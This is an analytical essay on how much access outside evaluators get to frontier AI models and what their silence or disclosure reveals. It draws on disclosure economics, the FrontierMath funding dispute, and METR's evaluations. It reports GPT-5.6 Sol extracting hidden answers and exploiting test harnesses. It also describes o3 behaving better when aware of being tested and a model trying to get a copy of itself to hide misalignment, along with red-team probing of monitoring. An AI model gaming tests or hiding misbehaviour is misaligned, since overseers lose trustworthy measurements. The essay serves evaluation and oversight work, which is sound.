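The tactic works only if people give the same answer whether or not they have something to hide. The Department of Justice's *Privacy "Glomarization"* (1986) explains why with the example of an agency that keeps files on criminal investigations. Ten people each ask whether the agency has a file on somebody. If it truthfully tells nine of them that it has no records, then tells the tenth that it can neither confirm nor deny, the tenth knows there is a file. To protect the person named in that file, the agency has to refuse all ten requests, including the nine it could have answered harmlessly.

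British law follows the same logic. *When to refuse to confirm or deny holding information*, guidance from the UK's information regulator, the ICO, quotes a tribunal as saying there would be little point in refusing to confirm or deny if authorities could do so only when they held the information.

An organisation that a lab has turned down must also keep quiet, or the silence of other evaluators becomes some evidence that they have access. This is a demanding condition, because the organisation has no access to protect and may have good reason to complain.

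### METR's confidentiality rules

As of 17 February 2026, METR handles this problem by sorting its information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to "internally siloed". The levels cover its access to nonpublic models, its relationships with labs, its policy work and its funding. Staff start the names of documents and Slack channels with the level, so that nobody has to remember how confidential each one is.

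METR treats nonpublic models most strictly. It gives each one an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", which staff use even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is. They also call the developer "playful-panda lab" instead of naming it. Only the researchers on that evaluation can prompt the model or read its output, and they work on a secret copy of METR's testing software that their colleagues can't open.

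Other rules deal with conversation. New staff practise responding to sensitive questions in individual training. METR gives them standard answers, logs slips and near-misses, and reviews what went wrong. Its list of easy mistakes includes calendar entries that give too much away when shown on the screens outside meeting rooms, and bets on public prediction markets about matters METR may have inside knowledge of.

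This list also includes the warning against confirming a lack of access. The rule on commenting about labs also seems meant to stop people from working things out by elimination. METR lets staff say that one lab's model did better than another's in a published test, but asks them to avoid saying, outside official communications, that no lab has anything close to a given capability. Most people who said that would be giving an opinion about public models, but when the speaker may have tested unreleased models, the statement is a clue about those too.

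METR does disclose its access when it reports on an evaluation, though, and it has been open about GPT-5.6 Sol. Outsiders can compare that with its silence about whether it can use Fable 5 without the block on AI research. Their conclusion should depend on who tends to speak up.

### How much silence gives away

Suppose there are 100 evaluators and half of them have special access. Only 10% of those with access disclose it, perhaps because most have signed confidentiality agreements. 60% of those without access say they don't have it, because they have less to lose.

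Of the 50 evaluators with access, 5 speak and 45 stay silent. Of the 50 without it, 30 speak and 20 stay silent. That leaves 65 silent evaluators, 45 of whom have access, so the chance that a silent evaluator has access is about 69%, up from 50% before anyone spoke. If nobody speaks, it stays at 50%.

In general, if a share *p* of evaluators have access, a share *a* of those say so, and a share *b* of the others say that they don't, then

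P(access | silence) = p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)(1 − b)]

The table keeps *p* at 50% and changes the rest.

| With access, say so | Without access, say so | Chance that a silent evaluator has access |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 50% |
| 10% | 60% | 69% |
| 10% | 100% | 100% |
| 60% | 60% | 50% |
| 60% | 10% | 31% |

The third row follows the same logic as the Justice Department's ten requests. If everyone without access says so, silence proves access. In the fourth row, many evaluators speak, but outsiders still can't infer anything from silence, because evaluators with and without access are equally likely to stay quiet.

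The last row may be closer to METR's situation. If evaluators usually announce good access and rarely complain about bad access, silence suggests that they didn't get good access. A reader who thinks METR would have been glad to announce unrestricted access to Fable 5 will take its silence as a sign that Anthropic refused, but one who thinks Anthropic would have forbidden the announcement won't. Neither can check, because the relevant habits and agreements are private too.

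In a large group, an occasional honest denial reveals little about the other evaluators. If those with access never comment and 10% of those without it deny having it, the chance that a silent evaluator has access rises only from 50% to about 53%. But few organisations can do this work, and in a small group each denial reveals much more. If a lab has said that two outside groups have its unrestricted model, and only three groups could plausibly be meant, one denial identifies both. METR's rule makes sense in that setting.

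It also has a price, because a policy that leaves a hacker at 50% leaves the public there as well.

### Why silence doesn't count against anyone

Economists have a well-known argument that this kind of secrecy should collapse by itself. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version in 1981, and CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) explains the steps in plain language. The argument applies to labs as follows.

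Suppose four labs give evaluators access that deserves scores of 90, 60, 30 and 0. The public can't see the scores, so it assumes the average, 45, for any lab that says nothing. The best lab therefore gains by proving its 90. The public then assumes that the silent labs average 30, so the lab with 60 proves its score too. The average for the remaining two falls to 15, and the lab with 30 does the same. This process, which economists call unraveling, leaves only the worst lab silent, so the public can infer its score of 0.

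The process works only if disclosure imposes little burden and the sender can prove its claims. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information*, an economics paper that reviews the later work, notes that the process stops partway when disclosure is burdensome. Suppose that disclosing leaves each lab worse off by the equivalent of 20 points. The labs with 90 and 60 still disclose, but the lab with 30 would be left with 10, and it can get 15 by staying silent along with the worst lab.

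Unraveling can also fail when silence has an innocent explanation. In work that *Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps* (2026) traces to Dye (1985) and Jung and Kwon (1988), the audience doesn't know whether the sender has any evidence, so a sender with bad evidence can pass for one with none. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) adds that the problem arises because a sender can't prove that it has no evidence.

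Confidentiality agreements discourage evaluators from speaking, since an evaluator that breaks one can expect to lose its access. They also give every silent evaluator an excuse. If any evaluator might have signed one, outsiders can't tell whether the lab gave a silent evaluator excellent access, gave it a crippled model or refused it outright. An evaluator that has signed nothing can say so, but it can't easily prove it.

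A lab's silence is more suspicious than an evaluator's, because a lab that gave an evaluator its best version can usually announce this or let the evaluator do so. However, the lab may also have stayed silent to avoid attracting more requests.

Ordinary readers probably aren't suspicious enough of silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had people play a game in which a sender could reveal private information or say nothing. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers judged silent senders too favorably unless they got repeated feedback on their errors. Readers of AI evaluations seldom get such feedback, and the public's generous assumptions about METR's 2023 pilots fit the pattern.

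### FrontierMath

Something similar happened with FrontierMath, a mathematics test made up of very hard unpublished problems. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, introduced it in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians wrote the problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. The launch paper didn't mention OpenAI.

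Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems and owned them. OpenAI had the problems and their solutions, except for a set of 50 that Epoch was still finalising, for which it would get only the problems. Epoch could test any model on the problems and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement publicly. Epoch asked for permission before the November launch but got it only before the announcement of o3, a new OpenAI model with a record score on the test.

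Even then, the disclosure was limited. On 20 December, the day of the announcement, a new version of the paper thanked OpenAI for its support. Epoch explained who owned the problems and who had the answers only after contributors and researchers complained.

Meanwhile, people had assumed the best about what they hadn't been told. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, the forum post that brought the matter to wide attention, quotes a reader who believed that only Epoch would run the test and that the questions and answers would stay fully private. A news article had reported that the problems were unpublished so that AI companies couldn't train on them. In fact, OpenAI ran o3 on the problems itself and reported a score of about 25%. Epoch's lead mathematician thought the score was legitimate but said that Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had run its own test. OpenAI had promised not to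 train on the problems, but only verbally.

Epoch's explanations of its silence differ a little. One of its staff wrote in the comments under the post that the contract "specifically prevented" Epoch from disclosing the source of the funding and OpenAI's access to the data. In its fuller statement, Epoch said the agreement didn't stop it from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was paying. Both can be true if the contract covered OpenAI's name and access but not the existence of a corporate sponsor. Epoch told some contributors about lab funding but not others. So the contract required part of the silence and carelessness accounts for the rest, but outsiders couldn't have distinguished the two.

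One commenter suggested a remedy in which people would regularly ask Epoch whether it had undisclosed funders, and it could answer yes, no or "can't reply". An organisation with no secret funder would say no, so "can't reply" would amount to yes. This would fail as a Glomar response, which is meant to neither confirm nor deny, but the idea is attractive for the public because it would reveal that a secret funder existed.

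The FrontierMath dispute shows what can happen when a lab controls whether an evaluator may mention a fact that changes the meaning of a score, although it concerned money and test questions rather than special access to a model. OpenAI had little reason to hurry, and it gave Epoch AI permission to disclose when it had a good result to announce. Epoch AI has concluded that it should have negotiated harder at the start. It now states on the test's page that OpenAI funded the test and has exclusive access to part of it.

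### What the public doesn't find out

The most basic fact readers need about a test is whether the evaluator used the full model or a weakened one, as the hidden safeguard on Fable 5 showed. METR's reports name the version, so this information is missing from informal remarks, tests that never lead to a report, and work by evaluators who are less careful about disclosure.

Outsiders will find it harder to tell whether access is getting worse. Suppose an evaluator asks five labs each year for a model without safeguards, and publishes a report whenever it gets one. Four labs agree in the first year and two in the second. In every report, the evaluator truthfully states that it had full access, but it never mentions the refusals. A reader might notice that there are fewer reports in the second year, but could put that down to a busy evaluator or a year with few releases.

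The public also can't tell which labs refuse access. A METR employee said in the July discussion that METR would "at some point" raise a denial of access publicly, and that it usually does so in the evaluation report. If the model was still unannounced, the employee expected METR to complain to the lab and wait for the release. If the missing access meant that METR couldn't rule out an imminent catastrophe, it would also tell the government. The employee, who develops methods and doesn't run evaluations, called this a guess. The plan makes sense when an evaluation goes ahead with poor access, but a lab that refuses all access may never appear in a report. Its reputation then doesn't suffer, while a lab that grants imperfect access can be publicly criticized for what it withheld.

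### Where secrecy is justified

There is a good case for secrecy about unreleased models. Competitors and investors can use the name of a lab and the date of a test to infer when a launch is coming. The public loses little in the meantime because it isn't relying on the model yet, although it may have an interest in knowing about dangerous models that labs use only internally. The secrecy also usually ends when the model is released.

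Cyber and biological work can justify secrecy for longer. The ICO describes a man who asked the Ministry of Defence about advanced weapons that it might or might not have. The tribunal upheld the ministry's refusal to confirm or deny, because even a "no" would help an enemy, who could stop preparing countermeasures. Similarly, a thief who gets a "no" from one evaluator can skip it and try the organisations that haven't answered.

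This is much harder to apply to a block on AI research in a model that anyone can buy. British public bodies that refuse to confirm or deny must generally justify the refusal by what a bare yes or no would reveal, not by the harm that releasing the underlying documents would do. Neither METR nor Anthropic has any duty under that law, but its test is useful here. Everyone knows that Fable 5 exists, that it has the block, and that METR tests models for AI research ability. A "yes" from METR wouldn't explain how to remove the block. It would tell rival developers where they might steal a key, but that risk is temporary. A "no", like the one about Apollo's access to Fable 5, wouldn't point them to any key. The remaining reason for silence is mostly the worry about further requests, which seems too weak to justify keeping the public from knowing how well outsiders can test a product already on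 sale.

If METR decided case by case which questions to answer, answering about Fable 5 would make its next refusal suspicious. It can avoid this by sorting questions according to facts that anyone can check. For example, it could always answer questions about AI research blocks on released models, and never answer questions about unreleased models or about cyber and biological safeguards. A refusal would then depend only on the type of question and reveal nothing about the answer. American agencies do something similar. OGIS explains that they may answer part of a request from their open files and refuse to confirm or deny what is in the classified ones.

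The evaluator would have to commit to the rule before it knew what access each lab would grant, and get the labs to accept it. It should also publish the rule, as the British regulator advises public bodies to do. METR's published account partly does this, but its strictest measures are for "nonpublic models", and it isn't clear whether a released model without its safeguards counts as one.

### Disclosure after release or in aggregate

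An evaluator that waits for the release, or for its key to expire, before stating what access it had should fix the date in advance. If it can choose the date later, it will choose one that suits it. *Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps* presents a model in which senders hold back bad evidence for a while if it carries a date, and may delay good evidence if it doesn't, so that it looks fresh. An evaluator should therefore also say when its access began and ended, or readers could mistake two days with the full model at the end of a project for two months.

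Another option is to publish totals without names. Each year an evaluator could report how many labs it asked for a model without safeguards and how many agreed. That would show whether access was getting worse. With so few labs, however, readers can sometimes work out from the totals which lab refused. If METR reported that four labs out of five had agreed, and its evaluations showed which four, everyone could identify the fifth.

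Pooling the figures would help. If ten evaluators each asked five labs for access, they would make 50 requests, and a fall from 40 acceptances to 30 would reveal little about how any one lab had treated any one evaluator. But the total could also hide a lab that had refused all ten. Somebody would have to name that lab to expose it, and evaluators who hope for access next year have reason not to.

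Labs themselves could publish how many evaluators asked for each kind of access and how many got it. They wouldn't need to identify the evaluators, and they couldn't plausibly blame a confidentiality agreement for leaving out their own refusals. If the labs that are more generous with access did this, readers would have good reason to think badly of those that didn't.

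## What evaluations miss when access is limited

An evaluator who is refused access to the full model either publishes nothing or tests something weaker, which can give the wrong answer. The evaluator may miss a dangerous ability that the model has (a false negative) or credit the model with more ability than it has (a false positive). Charnock and colleagues expect better access to reduce both errors. False negatives are usually more serious, since a lab may release a dangerous model because of one, but a false positive can delay a harmless release or teach people to ignore the next warning.

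### How restrictions distort results

Safeguards can make Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released on 22 September 2026, look weak, as they can with Fable 5. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 matches or beats Mythos 5.1 on every cyber evaluation in its system card. But Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that the public version sends most cybersecurity tasks to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic has also temporarily widened the classifiers' safety margin while it works on false alarms, so a customer's cyber score could improve in a few months without any change in the model.

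Short testing periods cause false negatives because some abilities show up only occasionally. If a model completes a dangerous task in 2% of attempts, an evaluator with time for 20 attempts has only a 33% chance of seeing it succeed at least once (1 − 0.98²⁰). With 200 attempts, the chance is 98%. Criminals who can keep trying for months may well find an ability the evaluator missed.

Evaluators also need time to build and fix their own tests. Charnock and colleagues write that with three weeks or less, they usually can't design new methods, build the software that lets a model use tools on a particular task, or rerun tests that failed. A bug in that software may make the model fail for reasons unrelated to its ability.

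Evaluators who can't see a model's chain of thought can end up with scores that are too high or too low. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, it had an AI system review the model's reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the review caught many cases of cheating that could otherwise have passed for real successes. It also helped METR decide that GPT-5 probably wasn't underperforming on purpose, which would have made the scores too low.

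Good behaviour is also hard to interpret if the model may know it is being tested. Apollo Research raised this concern about Claude Sonnet 4.5, which rarely deceived anyone in Apollo's tests. The model might have been honest, or it might have behaved well because it recognised the tests.

Evaluators who lack technical information often can't tell why a model got the score it did. In November 2025 METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% chance of completing tasks about 2 hours 42 minutes long, and concluded that the model was a low-risk, incremental improvement. That conclusion included a judgment that OpenAI had made no risk-critical changes to the model's architecture or training incentives. Nobody can learn about such changes by prompting the model, and the same score would be more worrying if it came from a new training method that might soon produce much larger gains.

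At a minimum, a lab can confirm or deny a specific point. OpenAI once assured METR that its internal results didn't contradict METR's findings. This helps, but the evaluator still has to trust the company it is supposed to be checking.

### A scale for describing access

To make such arrangements easier to compare, Charnock and colleagues separate access to the model, information about it and the time allowed for testing.

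Levels of model access differ in how much of the model's inner workings an evaluator can see. With black-box access, an evaluator can send prompts and read the output, sometimes including the chain of thought. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as log-probabilities, which record how likely the model was to produce each possible next piece of text. An evaluator can use these to estimate the chance of a rare answer directly, without waiting for it to turn up in 200 attempts. White-box access also lets the evaluator see the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes internally while producing an answer, and its gradients, which show how small internal changes would alter the output.

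The information may cover training data, how the lab deploys the model, the lab's own tests, or its safeguards. Charnock and colleagues combine all this into three access levels, each including everything in the level before it.

| | Access Level 1 | Access Level 2 | Access Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Prompts, saved versions from training, a helpful-only version, chain of thought, classifiers on or off | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, log-probabilities, control over how the model picks its words, classifier responses | Activations, gradients, fine-tuning towards a goal the evaluator defines, direct tests of the classifiers |
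| Information | Outline of training topics, system prompt (the lab's standing instructions), available tools, statements about internal tests, details of safeguards | Detailed internal test methods, deployment settings | Breakdown of training data, full internal reports and transcripts, safety datasets, filter thresholds |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
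| Suitable for | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large gains in capability | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the result |

Evaluators with Level 1 access are likely to find only obvious problems, so they can give only basic assurance. With Level 2 access, they can fine-tune the model and measure rare behaviour more precisely. With Level 3 access, they can also look for signs that the model is hiding what it can do. These levels are meant partly to clarify what counts as "appropriate" access under the EU's code of practice.

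Some evaluators don't even get Level 1 access. Apollo and UK AISI, for example, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues found no lab that had given an evaluator more than 20 business days, and no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model. They think Level 2 is clearly within labs' reach, but their evidence that labs already offer it comes from separate cases, one involving fine-tuning and another log-probabilities. They also had to rely on public documents, so some evaluators may have better access than the survey suggests and be keeping quiet about it.

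Generous access in one area can't fully make up for a restriction in another. An evaluator with four days won't have time to study a thousand pages of internal test results. An evaluator who has read all the training data but can't look inside the model may still miss a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular input triggers. More access in one area can still ease a limit in another. Log-probabilities, for example, save time because the evaluator needs fewer attempts to get a precise result.

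### Apollo's case for access to internals

Apollo Research argues in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), a policy post written with AVERI, that black-box testing has become inadequate for detecting deception because models are aware of being tested. The post cites an experiment in which Apollo and OpenAI measured how often OpenAI's o3 model took covert actions, meaning secret misbehaviour. When they removed reasoning about being evaluated from o3's chain of thought, the rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. In a separate comparison, inserting such reasoning lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. A test that o3 recognised could therefore make it look much safer than it was.

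The experiment shows that awareness changes behaviour, but it's only indirect evidence for white-box access, because the researchers had to edit the model's reasoning, which is different from reading its activations. Even this editing may now be harder for ordinary customers. For accounts opened since 31 August 2026, Anthropic stops users of Opus 5.5's API from editing the model's earlier context. Help Net Security reports that the aim is to make the model's abilities harder for others to copy.

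Anthropic's tests of an earlier model, Mythos Preview, are more direct evidence. Anthropic researchers compared the model's activations on contrasting sets of prompts and used the differences to build probes, which are simple detectors for a pattern inside the model. Using these probes and a tool that translates activations into words, they found unspoken awareness of being tested 6.5% of the time. The model mentioned such awareness in its reasoning only 0.8% of the time, so anyone reading only the chain of thought would have missed most of it. A later Anthropic method found signs of unspoken awareness 16% of the time. The true rate is uncertain because these methods are new and their results differ a lot.

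Apollo wants evaluators to have access to the raw chain of thought, activations, fine-tuning, and versions with fewer safeguards. It also wants them to be able to steer the model by changing its activations to suppress recognition that it may be in a test. Anthropic did this with Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview and saw some increase in certain kinds of misaligned behaviour. In general, Apollo thinks outside evaluators should get access equivalent to what the lab's own testers used, unless the lab can show that they don't need it or that an alternative works just as well.

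That seems a reasonable default, because labs would only have to share methods they already have. But Apollo goes too far when it says evaluators must assume that awareness always affects black-box results. A model that suspects it is being tested may still do its best on a coding problem, and if it solves the problem, it has shown that it can. Awareness is a much bigger problem for tests of honesty, where a model can do well by being honest only during the test.

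### The security objections

Deep access gives evaluators information that a competitor or attacker would want. Researchers have used log-probabilities to work out details of a closed model's architecture, and Charnock and colleagues warn that activations and gradients could reveal even more. Evaluators who can study the classifiers learn those classifiers' weaknesses. A malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a real cyberattack. Even honest evaluators who work with several labs might accidentally carry know-how from one to another.

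*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists the RUSI task force's seven categories of risk: theft of the model, reconstruction of its capabilities, manipulation of the model, bypassing its safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen credentials, and access that persists when it shouldn't. Google, itself an AI lab, helped pay for the project. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert complain that labs restrict access out of security concerns while evaluators lack the information they need to do good work. They don't conclude from the risks that evaluators should get less access.

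Stolen credentials are a danger. In August 2026 METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its API keys earlier that year and later systematically probed its publicly accessible systems. According to METR's *Updates*, the key gave access to public models, and METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information. A key to a model without safeguards would have been much more useful to them.

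Most of the proposed protections let evaluators study the model without getting a copy of it. The lab can keep the weights on its own servers and build an API that returns only the measurement an evaluator asks for, such as a probe's reading. It can also have evaluators work in a supervised room, give them accounts that expire, and log everything they do. Apollo suggests isolated test environments for the most sensitive work, but leaves the details to future research.

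Keeping the weights on the lab's servers doesn't prevent every leak, because the log-probabilities an evaluator receives can reveal the model's architecture. The lab would also have to limit how many log-probabilities an evaluator can collect, which would make the measurements less precise. More ambitious tools include secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a computer where several parties can run a calculation without seeing each other's data. Another is zero-knowledge proofs, with which a lab could prove a claim about its model without revealing the data behind it. Charnock and colleagues think such tools still need to become more efficient for large computations. Current enclaves, for instance, require all parties to be online at the same time.

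These objections are strongest against unrestricted white-box access. They don't justify giving an evaluator who already has a safeguard-minimised model only five days with it when twenty would be better. A longer test keeps an access key active for longer and takes more staff time, but the main obstacle is probably the release schedule.

### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026) published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June. OpenAI gave it API access to the final model and to a "railfree" version without the usual safeguards. METR could also read the raw chain of thought, and it received a guide to setting up Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and updated answers to a questionnaire about the company's main safety claims. This was better access than ARC Evals had in 2023, when it never tested the final GPT-4. METR didn't state how long it had for the tests, so readers can't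 compare that with the 20 business days in the Charnock scale.

METR tried to estimate Sol's 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete half the time. METR measures length by how long a task takes a person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that METR uses more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day.

Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests that METR would use to score it. METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it scored such attempts:

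- Counting them as failures, which is METR's standard method, gave 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours.
- Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.
- Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

Some invented numbers show how the same attempts can produce such different answers. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks of each length.

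| Task length | Honest successes | Cheating | Honest failures | Success rate, cheating fails | Success rate, cheating discarded | Success rate, cheating succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 8 | 0 | 2 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 4 hours | 4 | 4 | 2 | 40% | 67% | 80% |
| 16 hours | 1 | 7 | 2 | 10% | 33% | 80% |

If the evaluator counts cheating as failure, the success rate falls to 50% on tasks somewhere between one and four hours long. If the evaluator discards the cheating attempts, that point moves to between four and sixteen hours, but the last row then has only three attempts. Sol's 71-hour estimate was so uncertain for the same reason, because discarding the cheating left METR with no data on several informative long tasks. If cheating counts as success, the rate never falls to 50%, and the evaluator has to guess what would happen on tasks longer than any in the test.

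The standard method counts cheating as failure, which can produce a false negative because a model that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting cheating as success risks a false positive, because stealing an answer doesn't show that the model could have worked it out. METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It also cautioned that the prompts and the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats.

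METR still concluded that Sol couldn't fully automate AI research and didn't reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. Without a reliable time horizon, METR based these conclusions on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress. Anyone can follow the trend, but METR needed OpenAI's cooperation to see those scores before release.

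Some of the findings about cheating probably didn't need special access. Once Sol was commercially available, a customer with similar tasks could have caught it stealing answers by inspecting its actions and submissions. Reading the raw reasoning made the cheating easier to detect. It's also most likely how METR found that Sol often reasoned about the evaluation environment. A customer who couldn't see the reasoning could only have guessed at this.

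METR's view of OpenAI's safety practices depended most on special access. OpenAI told METR about incidents inside the company, including some in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported such behaviour, since this suggested that OpenAI would also catch something worse. METR was also reassured that OpenAI avoided training against the chain of thought, because such training could teach a model to hide its intentions.

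This inference is fair but fragile, because nobody can count the incidents that the monitoring missed. METR acknowledged that if future models seemed better behaved, they might only have learned to avoid detection, and that checking this would require deep access to internal systems. Later that year, one employee each from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks trying to get past OpenAI's internal monitoring. METR reported in October that they had found new vulnerabilities. They couldn't have found these by testing Sol alone, however good the version METR had.

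### Opus 5.5 and what METR learned later

METR (2026) had a narrower aim when it evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 in September. It assessed whether using the model would now dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. METR had API access over 10 business days, half the minimum in the Charnock scale, and used five tasks. One was a constrained version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. Another tested reasoning about conceptual arguments.

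METR called the evaluation preliminary. It didn't assess the model's alignment, whereas its report on Sol had at least discussed misbehaviour and what OpenAI did about it. METR also didn't try to verify whether Anthropic had complied with any threshold in the company's policies, although it had given a view on OpenAI's threshold for Sol.

Anthropic concluded that Opus 5.5 was far from being able to replace its researchers and that its internal measures showed no sustained doubling in the pace of development due to AI. It added that external testing had produced consistent findings. Ten days of testing can be consistent with a claim about the whole company's pace of work without confirming it, though it is easy to read Anthropic's wording as confirmation.

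Six weeks later METR published a much deeper study of the same question, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic shared sensitive internal data. The data included benchmark scores for unreleased models, estimates of how models were progressing, and interviews with researchers, according to a statement by Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (roughly 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

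This doesn't necessarily contradict Anthropic's September statement. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for most but not all of the increase, AI alone hasn't doubled it. Anthropic had also had several more weeks to build new models. But the assessment shows how much an evaluation of a single model can leave out. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that data from public models alone could suggest steady progress apart from one jump at Mythos. When the unreleased models are included, the data show progress speeding up.

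METR reports, however, that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. An evaluator with only public data may consider the wrong range of explanations, but even someone who has seen the internal data may be unable to settle on a single explanation.

### What public access can still support

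Public access works best for showing that a model can do something. If a customer gets the released version to complete a task without cheating, the model has that ability, and testing a version with fewer safeguards would be unlikely to change the conclusion. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability, because a safeguard, a bad prompt or bad luck could explain it. Customers can also test how well the released safeguards hold up, since they face the same ones as an ordinary attacker.

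Researchers can compare released models too. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 for eight hours of work on making a fine-tuning script run faster. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The study was only a pilot, and it doesn't show how either group would have done without AI. Anyone with accounts for both models could try the same method, but Fable's block on AI development work might make the difference look smaller than it is.

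Repeating tests on each new public release gives outsiders a record of progress that doesn't depend on a lab's permission, but the record will always lag behind what labs have internally. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues used public models for METR's November update (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026), though they warn that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure.

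Evaluators have the most freedom when a company publishes its model's weights. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on model evaluations since 2023. METR did 12 of them in partnership with developers. The other three, all from 2025, covered DeepSeek models, and one also covered Alibaba's Qwen models. Both Chinese companies published the weights of these models, and neither was involved in the tests. An evaluator with enough computing power can fine-tune such a model, read its activations and take as long as it likes. But it won't know what the company trained the model on, or what the company's staff noticed when using the model, unless the company chooses to say.

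## How dependence on goodwill affects what evaluators ask for and publish

An evaluator needs a company's cooperation to find out what the company knows about its own model, and an evaluator who hopes to be asked back has a reason to be easy to work with. A lab can influence an evaluation directly, for example through a contract that lets it approve the report, but an evaluator may also hold back without being asked, to protect the relationship. This is harder for readers to detect, because they can ask what a contract allows but can't easily spot a question the evaluator decided not to raise. The evaluator may also keep holding back after the lab has given up its right of approval.

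Much of the public evidence on both kinds of influence comes from METR, which has been unusually open about its terms.

### Invitations and requests

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC (2026) that an auditor who publishes an unfavourable report has to wonder, "Is my business going to dry up?"

METR has some protection against financial pressure from labs. It takes no payment for its assessments, although OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and tokens (free use of their models), which it also uses for its own research and engineering. CNBC reports that METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. If a lab stopped working with METR, METR could still pay its staff, but it would lose its special access and could do little more with that lab's models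 than anyone with an account.

A commercial evaluator can lose its access and its income together. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for the staff Accenture will embed at Anthropic, though Anthropic thinks such funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

The wish to stay on good terms also affects what an evaluator asks for. In the July 2026 discussion, a METR employee wrote that METR isn't very adversarial with labs from day to day, and that it has options it doesn't use and could get others it doesn't ask for. The employee's example was preregistration. METR could insist on publishing its methods before a test, so that readers could later check whether anyone had changed them after seeing the results.

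The employee's reason was that these options aren't what limits METR's work, as long as METR has editorial control. It is sensible for a small organisation to use its bargaining power to secure that control. But METR's editorial control was legally weaker than the remark suggests. In its June report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR acknowledged that OpenAI would have had the legal right to stop it from sharing conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, though OpenAI didn't use that right. An evaluator that relies on a lab's restraint has a further reason not to press its other demands.

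### What evaluators take on trust

After giving an evaluator access, a lab still decides what to show it and what only to tell it. *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5.1-Codex-Max* includes a table of assurances from OpenAI. OpenAI stated, among other things, that it had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities in the model, that no training had directly pushed the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and that it had shared any technique known to drastically improve performance. METR had not independently verified these statements and assumed for the assessment that they were true.

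METR had met the same problem when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models. It had to assume that many of Anthropic's answers were in good faith, and warned that its own practices would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review.

Government evaluators can run into this too, even with the backing of a state. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), OpenAI claimed to have fixed a problem with GPT-5.5's safeguards before launch and said its own outside testers had confirmed the fix. UK AISI couldn't properly test the final configuration, so it couldn't give the public its own answer on whether the fix worked.

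An evaluator can always ask a lab to prove something it has just stated, but the request can sound like an accusation, and the evaluator can't expect the lab to stay friendly after many of those. METR's table is a decent compromise because it at least shows readers which parts of the conclusion depend on OpenAI's word.

### Reports that labs had to approve

OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve both the Codex-Max report and the one on GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI had shared sensitive information under a non-disclosure agreement. METR's report on GPT-5, from August 2025, also carried a "Note on independence" about OpenAI's review. In a forum comment, Lucas Sato, who works at METR, listed what METR had redacted from that report:

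- further details and specific wording of an "assurance checklist"
- some longer extracts from the model's reasoning
- some context about an interim report that METR had given OpenAI on 1 August

Sato said none of this had affected METR's conclusions or tone. He thought the review was reasonable for a public report that METR didn't intend as robust formal oversight.

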